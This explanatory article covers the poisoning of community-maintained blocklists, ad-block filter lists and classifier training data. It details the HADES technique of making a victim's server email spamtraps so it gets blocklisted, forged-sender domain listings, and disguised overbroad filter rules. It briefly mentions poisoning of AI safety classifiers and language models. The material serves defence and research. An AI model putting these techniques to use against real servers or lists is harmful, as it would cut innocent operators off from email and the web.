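# Poisoning of community-maintained safety lists and classifier training data

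## Shared safety lists and datasets, and how they can be poisoned

Email services, web browsers, ad blockers and the companies that run AI models depend on filters, which are programs that decide whether to let each message, address or request through. Few operators gather everything their filters need, so most also use material from many outsiders, such as reports of spam and phishing (fake pages that imitate a bank or a login screen to steal passwords), rules for hiding advertisements, and examples of attacks on AI models. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of this material. An attacker can use it to make a filter block what it should allow, or let through what it should block, without tampering with the filter's own software.

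Some of this material consists of explicit rules. A blocklist names the addresses, domains or patterns that filters refuse, and an allowlist names entries that they must not block, even if people report them. EasyList, a volunteer-run list that most ad blockers use, reached 72,469 filter rules in 2019, according to the browser maker Brave (2020). One of Brave's sample rules, `||example.org/ad`, makes an ad blocker refuse any address on example.org whose path begins with "/ad". Another, `@@||example.org/advice`, makes an exception for a page of advice that the first rule would otherwise block. A person can read both rules, see what they do and notice the mistake that the exception corrects.

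The rest consists of labelled examples. Someone might collect 10,000 emails and mark each one as spam or legitimate, and a program then works out which features separate the two groups. In simple spam filters the features are words, and a word that appears mostly in spam makes the filter more likely to mark a new message as spam. The result is a classifier, a model that assigns labels using rules learned from the examples rather than written by a person. Developers build safety classifiers in much the same way. These label text as allowed or harmful before or after an AI model handles it, and their harmful examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI model give help it is trained to refuse. Reading the examples one by one reveals much less than reading a blocklist does, because a planted email looks like any of the other 10,000.

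Defenders pool this data because none of them sees enough alone. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how organisations share evidence of attacks, points out that attackers reuse an attack against many targets, while each target observes only its own instance. It cites a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats and 17% shared what they learned. Even services that specialise in collecting threat data have large gaps. *BotScan* (2026), which describes a method for finding the servers that control networks of hijacked devices, checked 382 live malicious addresses against three threat feeds. VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many vendors, flagged 300 of the addresses, URLhaus 267 and IBM X-Force 80.

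Speed is the other reason. According to Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, whereas the list stored on users' devices updated every 30 to 60 minutes. A review that takes a day would come too late for most such sites. Outside reports also improve detection. *PhishLang* (2024) found that two browser protection tools and two community-driven blocklists, PhishTank and OpenPhish, had low initial coverage of new phishing sites, and that detection rose significantly after the researchers reported the missed sites. So the people who run these lists have good reason to accept reports from strangers and act on them quickly, and an attacker can exploit both habits.

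### The path of an entry

Suppose a visitor to example.org sees an advertisement that the ad blocker missed. The visitor becomes a contributor by reporting it to EasyList, which takes questions and complaints through the code-hosting site GitHub, by email or on a forum. A maintainer, someone with the right to publish changes, looks at the page and writes a rule. Brave found that five main contributors made 76.87% of EasyList's commits, the logged changes to its file. Once the maintainer commits the rule, ad blockers fetch it. According to AdBlock's help pages, its filter lists update automatically. The next time anyone with an updated list opens example.org, the browser doesn't request the advertisement. The user hasn't approved the change and normally doesn't notice it.

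One commit therefore reaches a very large audience. In 2017 a maintainer removed an ad server's domain from EasyList after a copyright demand, and AdGuard complained in *Ad blocking is under attack* that this had unblocked the server for every ad blocker at once. Mistakes in the list spread the same way. According to Digiday, staff at the car-sales site Autotrader UK found that an EasyList rule had caused a malfunction that only some visitors saw.

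Many systems apply new list entries without human review. The phishing filter in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) imports entries from PhishTank, OpenPhish, URLhaus and two other feeds on a schedule, and a test run over four feeds took about eight seconds. When the same entry appears in two feeds, the filter treats the repetition as corroboration. This is reasonable if the feeds gathered their evidence independently, but the filter counts a false report twice if both feeds accepted it.

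The recipient of a shared list often has no way to check its entries. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three free lists of threatening domains, all built with community input. Only 665 domains appeared in all three, although two of the lists had 55,451 in common. One curator kept blocking a frequently visited domain that another deliberately left open. The paper also found that the lists largely lacked an easy way to learn why a domain was listed, which leaves an outsider unable to tell a well-founded entry from a planted one.

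### Four places to corrupt it

Submitting a false report is the easiest way to begin an attack because it requires no break-in. In *Attacks against machine learning*, which draws on experience with Gmail's filters, Bursztein (2018) advises designers to assume that someone will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

Many entries begin with a sensor, a machine that collects evidence automatically. An attacker can mislead a sensor without falsifying its records, by staging real activity for it to record. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an attack that Chung and Mok devised against Autograph, a system that writes blocking rules for computer worms. Autograph first looks for machines that behave as if infected, for instance by scanning the network, and then derives rules from the traffic those machines send. The attacker's machine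 scans the network until Autograph marks it as infected, then sends traffic that imitates ordinary visits to the victim's service. Autograph derives a rule from this traffic, and the rule blocks real visitors.

An attacker with a maintainer's account can skip review. The damage depends on what the list's rules can do, which is sometimes more than blocking. Security Affairs reported in 2019 that one rule option let list maintainers, under certain conditions, inject code into web pages through ad blockers with over 100 million users. Account theft is fairly common. ThreatCluster's *GitHub Maintainer Accounts Compromised in PolinRider Campaign* (2026) counted 162 malicious releases across 108 software packages. Florescu (2026), a programmer, described how a worm pushed a forged change into five of his projects and left him locked out of his GitHub account. Those attacks hit software projects,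 not filter lists, but EasyList's maintainers also work on GitHub.

The remaining weak point is the channel that delivers updates. Spam filters consult many email blocklists through the domain name system, the internet's address book. As Grooten (2018) explains in *Expired domain led to SpamCannibal's blacklist eating the whole world*, a filter checks the address 1.2.3.4 by looking up the name 4.3.2.1 under the list's own domain. Any answer means the address is listed, and a "no such name" error means it isn't. The domain of SpamCannibal, a defunct blocklist, expired in May 2018. A parking site took it over and answered every lookup, so every sender appeared to be a spammer. Cisco also let the domain of its much larger SpamCop service expire in January 2021, and mail servers rejected thousands of emails, as TechRadar reported in *Cisco antispam tool blocks thousands of emails following domain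 registration blunder*. Grooten suggests that users of such lists check that 127.0.0.1 is never listed and 127.0.0.2 always is.

Unlike those two lapses, the corruption of eScan, a commercial antivirus product, was an attack. On 20 January 2026 intruders used one of the vendor's regional update servers to send customers a malicious update for about two hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The update also changed the product's settings to block further updates, as Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* noted, and the vendor told affected organisations to contact it for the repair.

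### Poisoning, evasion and honest error

Evasion changes the item being inspected and leaves the list or classifier as it is. Arghire (2026), in *Bank Phishing Sites Show Fake 'Suspended' Pages to Evade Takedowns*, reported on more than 200 sites that showed a phishing page to first-time visitors and a fake "suspended account" notice to anyone who came back. This comes close to poisoning if the returning visitor is a reviewer who then dismisses a true report, because the shared list will be missing a phishing site.

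Honest errors can do the same damage. In August 2026, a bug at Google attached false malware labels to hundreds of sites on its Blogger service, according to TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive*. Outside suppliers also make mistakes. In September 2012, Google temporarily dropped one of the phishing feeds behind its Safe Browsing warnings over concerns about too many false alarms. Some errors occur because analysts have to pick the attacker's traces out of a mass of normal activity, which 13 of the 18 practitioners surveyed by Vasan and colleagues named as a recurring difficulty. An innocent address mistakenly included in a shared report becomes a false alarm for every recipient.

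Intent separates poisoning from error, but a maintainer can rarely observe it. An attacker who is caught can always call the wrong entry a mistake.

### Two error rates, and who wants each error

A false positive is a legitimate item that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful item that it passes. If a filter receives 1,000 legitimate emails and 100 harmful ones, and blocks 20 of the legitimate emails, its false positive rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. If it also passes 10 of the harmful emails, its false negative rate is 10/100, or 10%. Each rate has its own denominator, so even with a low false positive rate, many of the blocked emails can be legitimate. This filter blocks 110 emails, of which 20, close to one in five, are legitimate. By the same arithmetic, IBM X-Force's false negative rate on the *BotScan* addresses was 79%, and VirusTotal's was 21%.

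An attacker who wants the filter to fail broadly has to move these numbers a lot, but stopping a single email barely changes them. Blocking one more legitimate message raises the false positive rate from 2% to 2.1%, a change no maintainer would investigate.

A criminal would want a blind spot, a kind of harmful material that the filter misses, and at least one seller has advertised help with getting one. Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] Who Pays to Clear a Phishing Warning?*, cites a service found by the security company Infoblox that offered help with removing phishing warnings, at prices starting at about $80 per domain per month. The advertisement is not evidence that the service works.

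Overblocking, the refusal of legitimate material, can help an attacker in at least two ways. It can hurt a rival. Barreno and colleagues imagine a dishonest merchant who gets a filter to treat a competitor's customers as intruders. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues add a contractor who wants competing bids to go to the client's spam folder. Overblocking can also defeat the filter indirectly. Nelson and colleagues argue that once enough real mail lands among the spam, users switch the filter off or search the spam folder, and in both cases they see the spammer's advertisements. Bursztein adds revenge and covering tracks to the motives for false feedback.

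### A classification of attacks

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning filters by three distinctions. The first is whether the attacker influences the training data (a causative attack) or only the inputs to a finished filter (an exploratory attack). The second is whether the attacker wants the filter to miss attacks, which violates integrity, or to block legitimate items, which violates availability. The third is whether the attack has one specific target or can succeed against any target of a certain kind. Combining these distinctions gives eight classes, all of which Barreno and colleagues illustrate with spam examples.

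| Attacker influences | Error sought | One target | Anything of a kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Missed attacks | Harmless emails reuse the words of one planned spam, so the filter learns to accept it | The same preparation for a spam with many variants, any of which will serve |
| Training data | Blocked legitimate items | Spam full of a competitor's name and products, so the filter hides its bid | Spam padded with everyday words, so the filter hides normal mail |
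| Inputs only | Missed attacks | Synonyms replace the telltale words in one chosen spam | The spammer alters many campaigns and keeps whichever gets through |
| Inputs only | Blocked legitimate items | Spam with one person's forged return address buries that inbox in bounces and complaints | The same flood against any inboxes in an organisation |

The first example in the table works because simple filters ignore word order. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" contains the same words as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", so a filter that has learned to accept one will accept the other. The last row is a less clear fit, because a flooded inbox hides legitimate mail without the filter blocking any of it. The authors note that such attacks on the learning part of a system are uncommon, because someone who cannot reach the training data has easier ways to cause disruption.

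The scheme was made for classifiers, but it also applies to lists if "training data" includes the reports and sensor records from which maintainers derive entries. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, now uses "poisoning" for attacks during training and "evasion" for changed inputs after deployment. It keeps integrity and availability as attacker goals and adds privacy. The two schemes differ in places. Barreno and colleagues count the hidden bid as an attack on availability, but NIST would presumably put it under integrity, where it places targeted poisoning.

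Two further properties of a poisoning attack affect how hard it is to catch. One is whether the labels are correct. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "clean label" for poisoned examples that a human judge would consider correctly labeled. The contractor's emails in the table are clean-label examples. They really are spam, so a reviewer who checks the label finds nothing to correct. The harm comes from the other words in the emails.

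The other is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker supplied or shaped. Barreno and colleagues cite a bound that Kearns and Li proved in 1993. If a learner must keep its error rate to at most ε, an attacker with full control over a share β of the examples can in general prevent this whenever

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

For a permitted error of 1%, that share is 0.01/1.01, just under 1% of the data. The result assumes a worst-case attacker, and real attackers seldom have that much control. But Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, without choosing any of the labels.

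## Email blocklists: getting an innocent server listed

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started keeping a list of the machines that had sent them spam. Other network managers wanted to use the list, so Rand and Vixie began distributing it through the domain name system (Levine, 2010, *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*). Most email blocklists still work this way. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) reports that more than 700 public lists were known and that tens of thousands of sites used the most popular. An attacker can get an innocent mail server onto many of these lists without breaking into anything, and in one test three emails were enough to get a server listed.

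### What a listing does

Every mail server has an IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. When a server tries to deliver an email, the receiving server makes the reversed-address lookup that Grooten described, normally before it accepts the text of the message. If the sender is on the list, the lookup returns a code that by convention begins with 127, and the rest of the code can give the reason for the listing. Spamhaus, the organisation behind the most widely used blocklists, returns 127.0.0.2 for a source of spam and 127.0.0.4 for a machine infected with malware. Levine notes that most mail servers ignore the difference and treat any answer as a listing.

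The receiving server then usually refuses the email and sends back a bounce message. Many servers check several lists in turn and refuse at the first match, so a wrong entry on any one of them stops the mail. Others treat a listing as one factor in a score, so a message with nothing else against it may still get through. Some blocklists hold domain names instead of IP addresses, and the receiving server looks up the domain in the sender's address. Levine warns that whoever configures a server to use any of these lists is entrusting part of the server's management to the people who run the list.

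In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how many email servers use blocklists. Coremail, a large Chinese email provider, gave them 190 million bounce messages from its customers' emails between June 2022 and September 2023. Bounces often name the blocklist responsible, so the researchers searched for those names and found 307,244 domains that used at least one blocklist. Of these, 288,514 (94%) used Spamhaus. Among the 100 domains that received the most email from Coremail's customers, 53 used a blocklist, and all 53 used Spamhaus. The true totals must be higher, because some servers refuse mail without naming a list. The researchers also deliberately got a server onto Spamhaus's list and used it to email 15 popular providers. Seven of them, including Outlook, Yahoo and iCloud, refused more than 99% of the messages.

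Most of the domains in the study (295,550) relied on a single blocklist, so they had no second list to check a wrong entry against.

### Who supplies the evidence

An organisation, or occasionally one person, decides what goes on each email blocklist, but outsiders supply most of the evidence, usually without knowing it. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* describes a worldwide team that maintains its main list day and night, with a new version every five minutes. At NordSpam, a small operation, the *Policy* requires a person to review every entry before it goes on the list.

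Much of the evidence comes from spamtraps, email addresses that no honest sender should know. Maintainers leave them where spammers collect addresses, such as the source code of web pages. Some traps have never been used by anyone, while others are abandoned addresses that once belonged to real people. Since nobody at the address has asked for mail, the maintainer infers that whoever writes to it is mailing strangers in bulk. *How I Run This List*, the policy of one small list, states the rule without qualification: "Any mail sent to spamtrap addresses is spam." The sender goes on the list for 24 hours.

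Some maintainers also run relay servers that filter spam from their customers' incoming mail and forward the rest, so the maintainers can see who sent each message. Others take email logs or threat data from partner organisations. Li and colleagues studied the 29 maintainers whose lists appeared in Coremail's bounces and found that they relied heavily on these automatic sources, above all on traps. An attacker can exploit these sources without filing false reports, which matter more for phishing lists.

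### Making the victim write to a trap

An email to a trap is good evidence of spamming only if the sender chose to write to that address. An attacker who knows a trap's address can make someone else's server send an email there, and the maintainer will count the email against that server even if it contains no spam. Li and colleagues call this the HADES attack and describe three variants.

In the internal attack, the attacker opens an ordinary account with the victim's email provider and uses it to email spam traps. The provider can hardly prevent this, because a trap looks like any other address, and the listing affects every customer whose mail leaves through the same server. The external attack needs no account, because the attacker uses a form on the victim's website, such as a newsletter sign-up, to make the site's server email the trap. In the forgery attack, the attacker sends email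 from another machine with the victim's domain in the sender fields. This can't get the victim's IP address listed, but it can get the domain listed if the list's maintainer doesn't check for forged senders.

The internal and external attacks resemble the attack on Autograph, in which the sensor recorded real traffic that the attacker had staged. They also resemble clean-label poisoning in that the maintainer's record is accurate. The victim's server did send an email to a trap, so a reviewer who checks the record will confirm it.

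Something close to the external attack happened in August 2016, although it targeted the people receiving the email. Spamhaus' *Subscription Bombing* (2016) describes how bots entered more than 100 government email addresses into newsletter forms at over 1,000 requests a minute. The flood made the inboxes useless, and Spamhaus responded by listing the IP addresses that sent the most of this mail. According to Krebs on Security (2016), some belonged to the largest companies that send newsletters for well-known brands, and those companies soon heard from clients whose marketing email wasn't arriving.

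The senders' innocence is debatable. Spamhaus's chief executive, Steve Linford, blamed badly run newsletters that subscribed any address without checking for consent. But Spamhaus also reported that many of the abused newsletters did ask new subscribers to confirm, and that the confirmation requests alone caused a substantial problem. It recommended that senders keep asking for confirmation and add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. This makes sense against thousands of automatic requests, but would do less against a HADES attacker, who may need only a handful of emails and could fill in the forms by hand.

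### The field tests

For ethical reasons, Li and colleagues attacked only their own servers, eight machines rented from Alibaba Cloud with the company's permission. They sent emails to likely traps, relay servers and partners' domains, at no more than one per second, and explained the research in each email. They then monitored the blocklists for their servers. They ran the timing tests three times, each with a new IP address and domain, and averaged the results.

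The researchers got their servers or domains listed by 14 of the 29 maintainers. Traps alone were enough for 13 of the 14, and those 13 supply more than 98% of the domains that use blocklists. Relay servers worked against six maintainers and partners' data against two. The table gives the fastest average time for six of the maintainers that listed the researchers' IP addresses.

| Maintainer | Domains using its lists | Time until listed | Automatic removal after |
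|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus | 288,514 | 3 minutes | 7 days |
| SpamCop | 15,825 | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Uceprotect | 3,304 | 1.5 hours | 7 days |
| Junkemailfilter | 3,157 | 3 minutes | 7 days |
| Surriel | 1,575 | 24 hours | 14 days |
| Brukalai | 14 | 1 hour | 30 days |

The slowest list took 24 hours to add the servers. Once the emails stopped, most lists removed the servers automatically after 7 to 30 days. SpamCop was the quickest, at three days, but during that time it kept removing and relisting them at intervals of five minutes to an hour.

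The broadest test ran for five hours at one email per second, about 18,000 emails in all. Spamhaus listed the server for a week after only three emails, sent a minute apart to a single trap domain. That works out to 3,360 minutes of blocking for each minute of sending, and the attacker can start again when the listing expires. Repeat attacks may become more effective, because some maintainers punish repeated listings with longer terms or withdraw the option of early removal.

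Getting a domain listed took longer, usually more than six hours. The researchers also tested forgery by sending emails in the names of three of their own domains. They made the emails fail both standard identity checks, SPF (a published record of the servers allowed to send for a domain) and DKIM (a cryptographic signature). Spamhaus, Surbl and Junkemailfilter listed the domains anyway. Using a subdomain was enough to get the whole domain listed.

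The targeted servers were all new and had no record of sending wanted mail. An established provider sends millions of legitimate messages, and a maintainer could weigh a few trap hits against that volume. Some maintainers may already do this, but their listing rules are secret. The paper responds that blocklists often include well-known servers too, so a long history can't offer much protection.

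### How exposed are large senders?

To support that answer, the study checked 50,987 outgoing mail servers of popular email providers and websites against the blocklists every 12 hours for two months. In that time, 39,201 of the servers (77%) appeared on at least one list. The reasoning is that a server on a maintainer's allowlist could never appear on that maintainer's blocklist, so any server that did appear is not on the allowlist and an attacker could get it listed again.

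That inference is reasonable, but the 77% overstates the practical danger because it counts a listing by any maintainer, including some whose lists hardly anyone uses. Spamhaus listed 8,826 of the servers (17%). A past listing also doesn't prove that the maintainer made a mistake, since large providers do send spam when criminals hijack their customers' accounts, and it doesn't prove that three emails would cause another listing. But the servers that Spamhaus didn't list in those two months may be just as unprotected, so 17% isn't an upper limit.

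Losing one server would barely affect a provider with thousands of them, but about half of the popular domains in the study sent their mail through fewer than 20, and an attacker could try to get most of those listed. Sending limits are unlikely to prevent this because free mailboxes usually allow more than 500 emails a day. Among the 100 most popular websites, 53 offered updates by email. The study also found sign-up forms on 528 government domains in 59 countries, and a manual check of 50 confirmed nine in ten.

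Coremail's logs contain the nearest thing to evidence from a real victim. Many of Spamhaus's traps use misspellings of popular email domains, so ordinary users write to them by accident. Coremail's customers sent 64,785 emails to such traps in 15 months. On 6 February 2023 they sent 1,690, and other servers refused 476,108 of Coremail's emails because Spamhaus had listed its servers, compared with a daily average of 18,847 refusals. Li and colleagues attribute the jump to the emails that reached the traps. They may be right, but a burst of real spam from one customer could have caused both the emails to the traps and the listings.

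For some victims the damage could go beyond email, because some registries (the companies that run domain endings such as .xyz or .online) take blocklisted domains offline. The study tracked 219,961 newly registered domains for a month. Blocklists picked up 7,019 of them, and registries took 398 of those offline. The removals were concentrated in 11 endings run by four registries, where more than half of the listed domains went offline, compared with less than 10% under the other endings. One of the four, Radix, acted within about a day. Together the four registries run 51 endings.

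Combined with the forgery test, this suggests that an attacker could get a stranger's domain taken off the internet. Nobody has demonstrated the full attack, from forging mail from a domain to a registry removing it. Every domain in the study's sample was new, and registries may be slower to remove one that has served a working business for years.

### Getting off the list

A victim who doesn't want to wait for the listing to expire can ask for early removal. Maintainers typically want proof that the applicant owns the server and an explanation of the abuse, but the victim of a HADES attack has no abuse to explain and may not know what triggered the listing. Lewis and Sergeant advise maintainers to publicly record the reasons for each entry, but let them withhold anything that would reveal a trap. Li and colleagues go further and say that maintainers must not show applicants the emails they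 received, because attackers could use them to identify traps. These precautions make sense, but they leave an innocent applicant unable to see the evidence.

Of the 29 maintainers, six make early removal especially hard. Gbudb doesn't offer it. Justspam requires that the server be absent from 14 other popular lists. S5h accepts requests only from the listed address itself, which shuts out a hosting company's customers because they don't control the shared machine. Uceprotect, Spfbl and Backscatterer charge for early removal, and the cost can reach $500.

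Lewis and Sergeant reject fees for removal. They accept charging people to use a blocklist, but say that charging the people on it comes "perilously close to notions of extortion". HADES strengthens the objection, because a maintainer that charges for removal would profit from an attack on its own list. Spamhaus never charges for removal and warns that anyone who offers it for a fee is running a scam. For its main list, though, the internet provider responsible for the address must make the request, so a small company depends on its provider to do so.

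Blocklist maintainers have a reason to be difficult about removals, since a spammer can fill in a removal form as easily as an innocent company can, and will give the same explanation. Levine (2025) wrote on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, that everyone on a blocklist insists the listing is a mistake and that they are often lying. Real mistakes occur, but they are hard to distinguish from the false claims.

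Lewis and Sergeant favour removal with no questions asked, at least for automatic lists that detect spam quickly. Such a list will catch a removed spammer again almost at once, so the maintainer loses little by granting every request, and a wrongly listed server is free again within minutes. Lewis and Sergeant also suggest limiting how often an address can apply, with longer lockouts for those that keep returning, to stop spammers from abusing the removal form. This works well for a single mistake but badly against an attacker who relists the victim after every removal, because the victim then looks exactly like a spammer who is abusing the form.

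### Proposed fixes and the maintainers' replies

Li and colleagues propose changes at every stage of a blocklist's work. The clearest improvement would be to check the sender's identity before listing a domain. This would stop the forgery attack and let through little extra spam, because the maintainer could still list the IP address that sent the forged email. It would not stop the other two variants, in which the email actually comes from the victim's server.

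Maintainers could also read a sample of the trapped emails before listing their sender. Many external attacks would then fail, because a request to confirm a newsletter subscription doesn't look like spam. An internal attacker writes the email, though, and can make it look like spam. Requiring a server to hit several traps before it is listed would force the attacker to send more than three emails, but perhaps not many more. The authors linked 140,449 domains to Spamhaus's traps, so someone who has found one trap may well have found others.

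Larger allowlists would protect the big email providers. Only four of the 29 maintainers publish an allowlist, and none of the five most popular does. But spammers also send through those providers and could exploit a permanent exemption. A narrower remedy is to list a domain and an IP address as a pair, so that one customer's listing doesn't block mail from everyone else on the same machine. Receiving servers would then have to look up pairs, which means changing software all over the internet.

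The HADES researchers also want maintainers to make traps harder to recognise and to be more careful with misspelled domains, which catch honest people. They advise email providers and registries not to rely on one list. How a server combines its lists makes a large difference. *Improving the Accuracy of Blocklists by Aggregation and Address Reuse Detection*, by Ramanathan, Yu and colleagues, uses 157 blocklists and points out that merging them can multiply the wrong entries. Refusing mail only when several lists agree avoids this, but it isn't a full defence against HADES, since one series of test emails got the HADES researchers' servers onto most of the vulnerable lists.

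The researchers reported the flaw to all 14 maintainers before publishing, and five, not including Spamhaus, had replied by the time the paper appeared. Spfbl promised a fix. SpamCop and Mailspike confirmed the attack but said defences would be difficult because of the cost. Gbudb and Surbl accepted that it could do harm but said it didn't affect them significantly, although Surbl was one of the three blocklists that had listed forged domains.

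Cost is an understandable objection, since many lists are free to use and reading emails takes staff. Lewis and Sergeant argue that a blocklist only expresses an opinion and that the administrator who acts on it is responsible. Li and colleagues suspect that some maintainers use this view as a reason not to invest in defences, while most email providers lack the means to build their own lists. The owner of the blocked server bears the damage but is a customer of neither the list maintainer nor the email provider.

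### Changes since February 2025

Spamhaus has since made some listings easier to understand. It added a troubleshooting step to its public checker for servers on its CSS list, which covers senders with a poor reputation. Spamhaus Technology, its commercial partner, says the system grants removal requests automatically where it can. Spamhaus also invites the public to submit suspicious material through its Threat Intel Community, which gives it more data on spam and phishing but also gives strangers another way to supply evidence.

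None of these changes affects what happens when a server sends mail to a trap address. *Does Spamhaus matter in 2025* (August 2025), a post on the email delivery blog Spam Resource, warned that companies can still end up on the list if they mail enough outdated or mistyped addresses, and reported that several had that year.

The same month, Spamhaus listed the server that carries NANOG, the network operators' mailing list. A member reported on the list that by the next morning the entry was gone and the delayed messages were going out. Levine (2025), in *FYI*, explained that Spamhaus's CSS is an automatic system that draws on many clues, some of them obscure. The listing surprised him because CSS has a low error rate and he hadn't seen a false positive like this for some time. Nobody suggested an attack. The case shows how quickly Spamhaus can correct an error that affects a well-known server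 whose users understand blocklists, but a small company might wait longer.

Spamhaus has also restricted free lookups that arrive through large networks. It cut off Microsoft's network in April 2025 and Korea Telecom's that September, and began blocking Oracle's in April 2026. Spamhaus Technology says it can't tell how much each user behind Oracle's network is consuming. Spamhaus says administrators who don't switch to a free registered service risk losing some or all of their incoming email. The loss would probably result from the habit Levine described in 2010 of treating any answer as a listing.

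Meanwhile, fewer alternatives remain. SORBS, founded in 2001, shut down in June 2024, and Heise's *Blocked out* reported fears that spammers might take it over. NiX Spam followed in January 2025 after two decades. Spam Resource's *NixSPAM blocklist shuts down* (2025) urged administrators to stop using it as soon as possible, because dead lists often begin to match every sender. Heise's *Spam filter* saw no need to rush because the operator, following Lewis and Sergeant's advice, would keep the service running without entries for at least six months. Both lists were among the 15 that the HADES study had failed to manipulate.

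## Ad-blocking filter lists: crowd errors and the power of list authors

Some email blocklists add a server before anyone reviews the evidence, but EasyList's editors update their list by hand, so an outsider who wants it to block an innocent page has to persuade an editor first. However, the editors make mistakes that can go unnoticed for weeks, and ad blockers have sometimes let rule authors do far more than block ads.

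### Blocking, hiding and making exceptions

A blocking rule stops the browser from making requests that match it. AdGuard gives the example `||example.org^$script,third-party,domain=example.com`. The part before the dollar sign covers every address on example.org, and the `^` marks where the site's name must end. The options after the dollar sign limit the rule to scripts that pages on example.com load from example.org. Other options change what a rule does, and developers keep adding new ones. According to AdGuard's *How to create your own ad filters*, the company started from the rule language of Adblock Plus, another ad blocker, and later extended it.

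A hiding rule lets the request through but hides the result. In *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks*, a study of EasyList's history, Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues (2019) cite the rule `missoulian.com###PG_fb`, which hid the part of a newspaper's pages labelled "PG_fb" in the site's code. Without the site's name at the front, the rule would have hidden anything with that label on any website. The earlier rule for a page of advice, `@@||example.org/advice`, was an exception rule.

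A bad blocking rule can stop a shop's checkout from working, and a bad hiding rule can make an article disappear. A bad exception rule breaks nothing, so the only symptom is an ad that should not be there.

### Many reporters, few editors

Rick Petnel started EasyList in spring 2005 and wanted it to be simple and easy to edit, according to EasyList's *About*. By January 2019 more than 173 million devices used it, and Google had begun using address patterns based on EasyList in Chrome to block ads on sites that break an industry standard for acceptable advertising. A mistake in the list could therefore affect people who had never installed an ad blocker.

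Only a few people decide on the reports that users send in. EasyList named four maintainers in March 2026. A site owner who wants a rule removed should identify the rule or the commit that added it. The maintainers don't promise a quick decision, they ignore people who argue, and they won't reopen a case they have decided. They say that an exception for one site could oblige them to make one for everybody. This firmness protects the list from advertisers, who have an incentive to keep asking, but it is hard on an innocent owner who doesn't know which of some 70,000 rules is causing the trouble.

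Other lists recruit more openly. The *uAssets* project, which maintains the ad blocker uBlock Origin's own lists, welcomes any contributor and lets those who prove valuable publish changes. An attacker could earn that right by fixing real problems for a few months. AdGuard includes outside lists in its products, but says a list needs at least six months of support and ten updates a month, and must not contain too many rules that break pages. These conditions exclude neglected and careless lists, but a malicious author could meet all of them.

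### Nine years of mistakes

Alrizah and colleagues reconstructed EasyList's history from November 2009 to December 2018. After discarding duplicates and mere reorderings, they had 55,607 versions, about 17 a day, in which 27 editors added 534,020 rules and removed 448,479. They also collected 23,240 discussion threads from EasyList's public forum, 17,968 about missed ads and 5,272 about legitimate content that the list had blocked.

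To find out how long the wrongful blocks lasted, the researchers had to recreate them. They looked for threads in which an editor had replied with a link to the filter list version that fixed the problem, then applied that version and the one just before it to an archived copy of the page. If the older version removed parts 1, 2, 3 and 5 of a page and the newer one removed only 1, 2 and 3, the older version had removed part 5 by mistake. The researchers next traced when part 5 first appeared on the page and when the faulty rule first appeared in the list. The error began on the later of those two dates. They managed this for 570 of the 2,203 pages they tried.

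More than half of the errors lasted over a month before anyone reported them, while about 15% were reported within a day. A site's popularity made little difference, although errors on the least popular sites lasted longest. After a report, the editors took an average of 2.09 days to correct a wrongful block and 6.05 days to deal with a missed ad.

Both figures for wrongful blocks probably make the system look better than it was. The 2.09 days come only from reports that an editor answered with a link to the fix, which leaves out reports that editors ignored. The durations cover only errors that someone eventually reported, on pages that the Internet Archive had saved and that didn't require a login. Corrections also took time to reach users, because for years Adblock Plus fetched a new copy of EasyList only every four days. It switched to daily updates shortly before the study appeared.

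Alrizah and colleagues blamed each error on whoever acted second. They held the editors responsible when a new rule matched something already on a page, and the site's designers responsible when they picked a name or address that an existing rule matched. On this basis, the editors caused about 65% of the errors and the designers about 35%, though the designers caused more on the 500 most popular sites.

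Most of the editors' errors came from rules that were too broad. Of the faulty rules that blocked requests, 68% matched a fragment of an address that unrelated addresses might also contain. Faulty hiding rules most often removed whole sections of a page, such as headers and articles.

### What a deliberate error would look like

An editor who wanted to damage a website, or a thief using an editor's account, could write a slightly overbroad rule that would look to other editors like a familiar kind of mistake. If the rule went unreported for 30 days and then took 2.09 days to correct, 93% of the damage would occur before the report, so faster repairs would hardly help the victim.

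A deliberate error could also last longer than an accidental one, because the attacker chooses where to put it. A rule that breaks the order form on an inner page of a small shop's site will draw fewer complaints than one that blanks a newspaper's front page. Customers who can't complete an order may blame the shop, and an owner who browses without an ad blocker will find that the form works.

Someone who can only send reports has a harder task, because they must convince an editor that legitimate content is an ad. Alrizah and colleagues could link 3,700 missed-ad reports to a change in the list. Anonymous users sent 853 of them, and editors acted on those 853 in 1.80 days on average. Only the editors' own reports led to faster changes. The researchers think this raises doubts about the anonymous reports' credibility.

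The rejected reports suggest that editors checked anonymous reports before acting on them. The researchers found 3,750 missed-ad reports that the editors had rejected or closed. Most lacked detail, and about 8% came from people whose computers were infected with software that inserted ads, which no EasyList rule could have fixed. The editors' speed is compatible with checking, since opening a page and looking for the ad can take only a minute.

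The study measured honest mistakes and how advertisers evade the list. It didn't look for poisoning by editors or reporters, and it doesn't document a case. It therefore shows how long a harmful rule can stay on the list, but not how often anyone has deliberately added one.

### How advertisers use the exceptions

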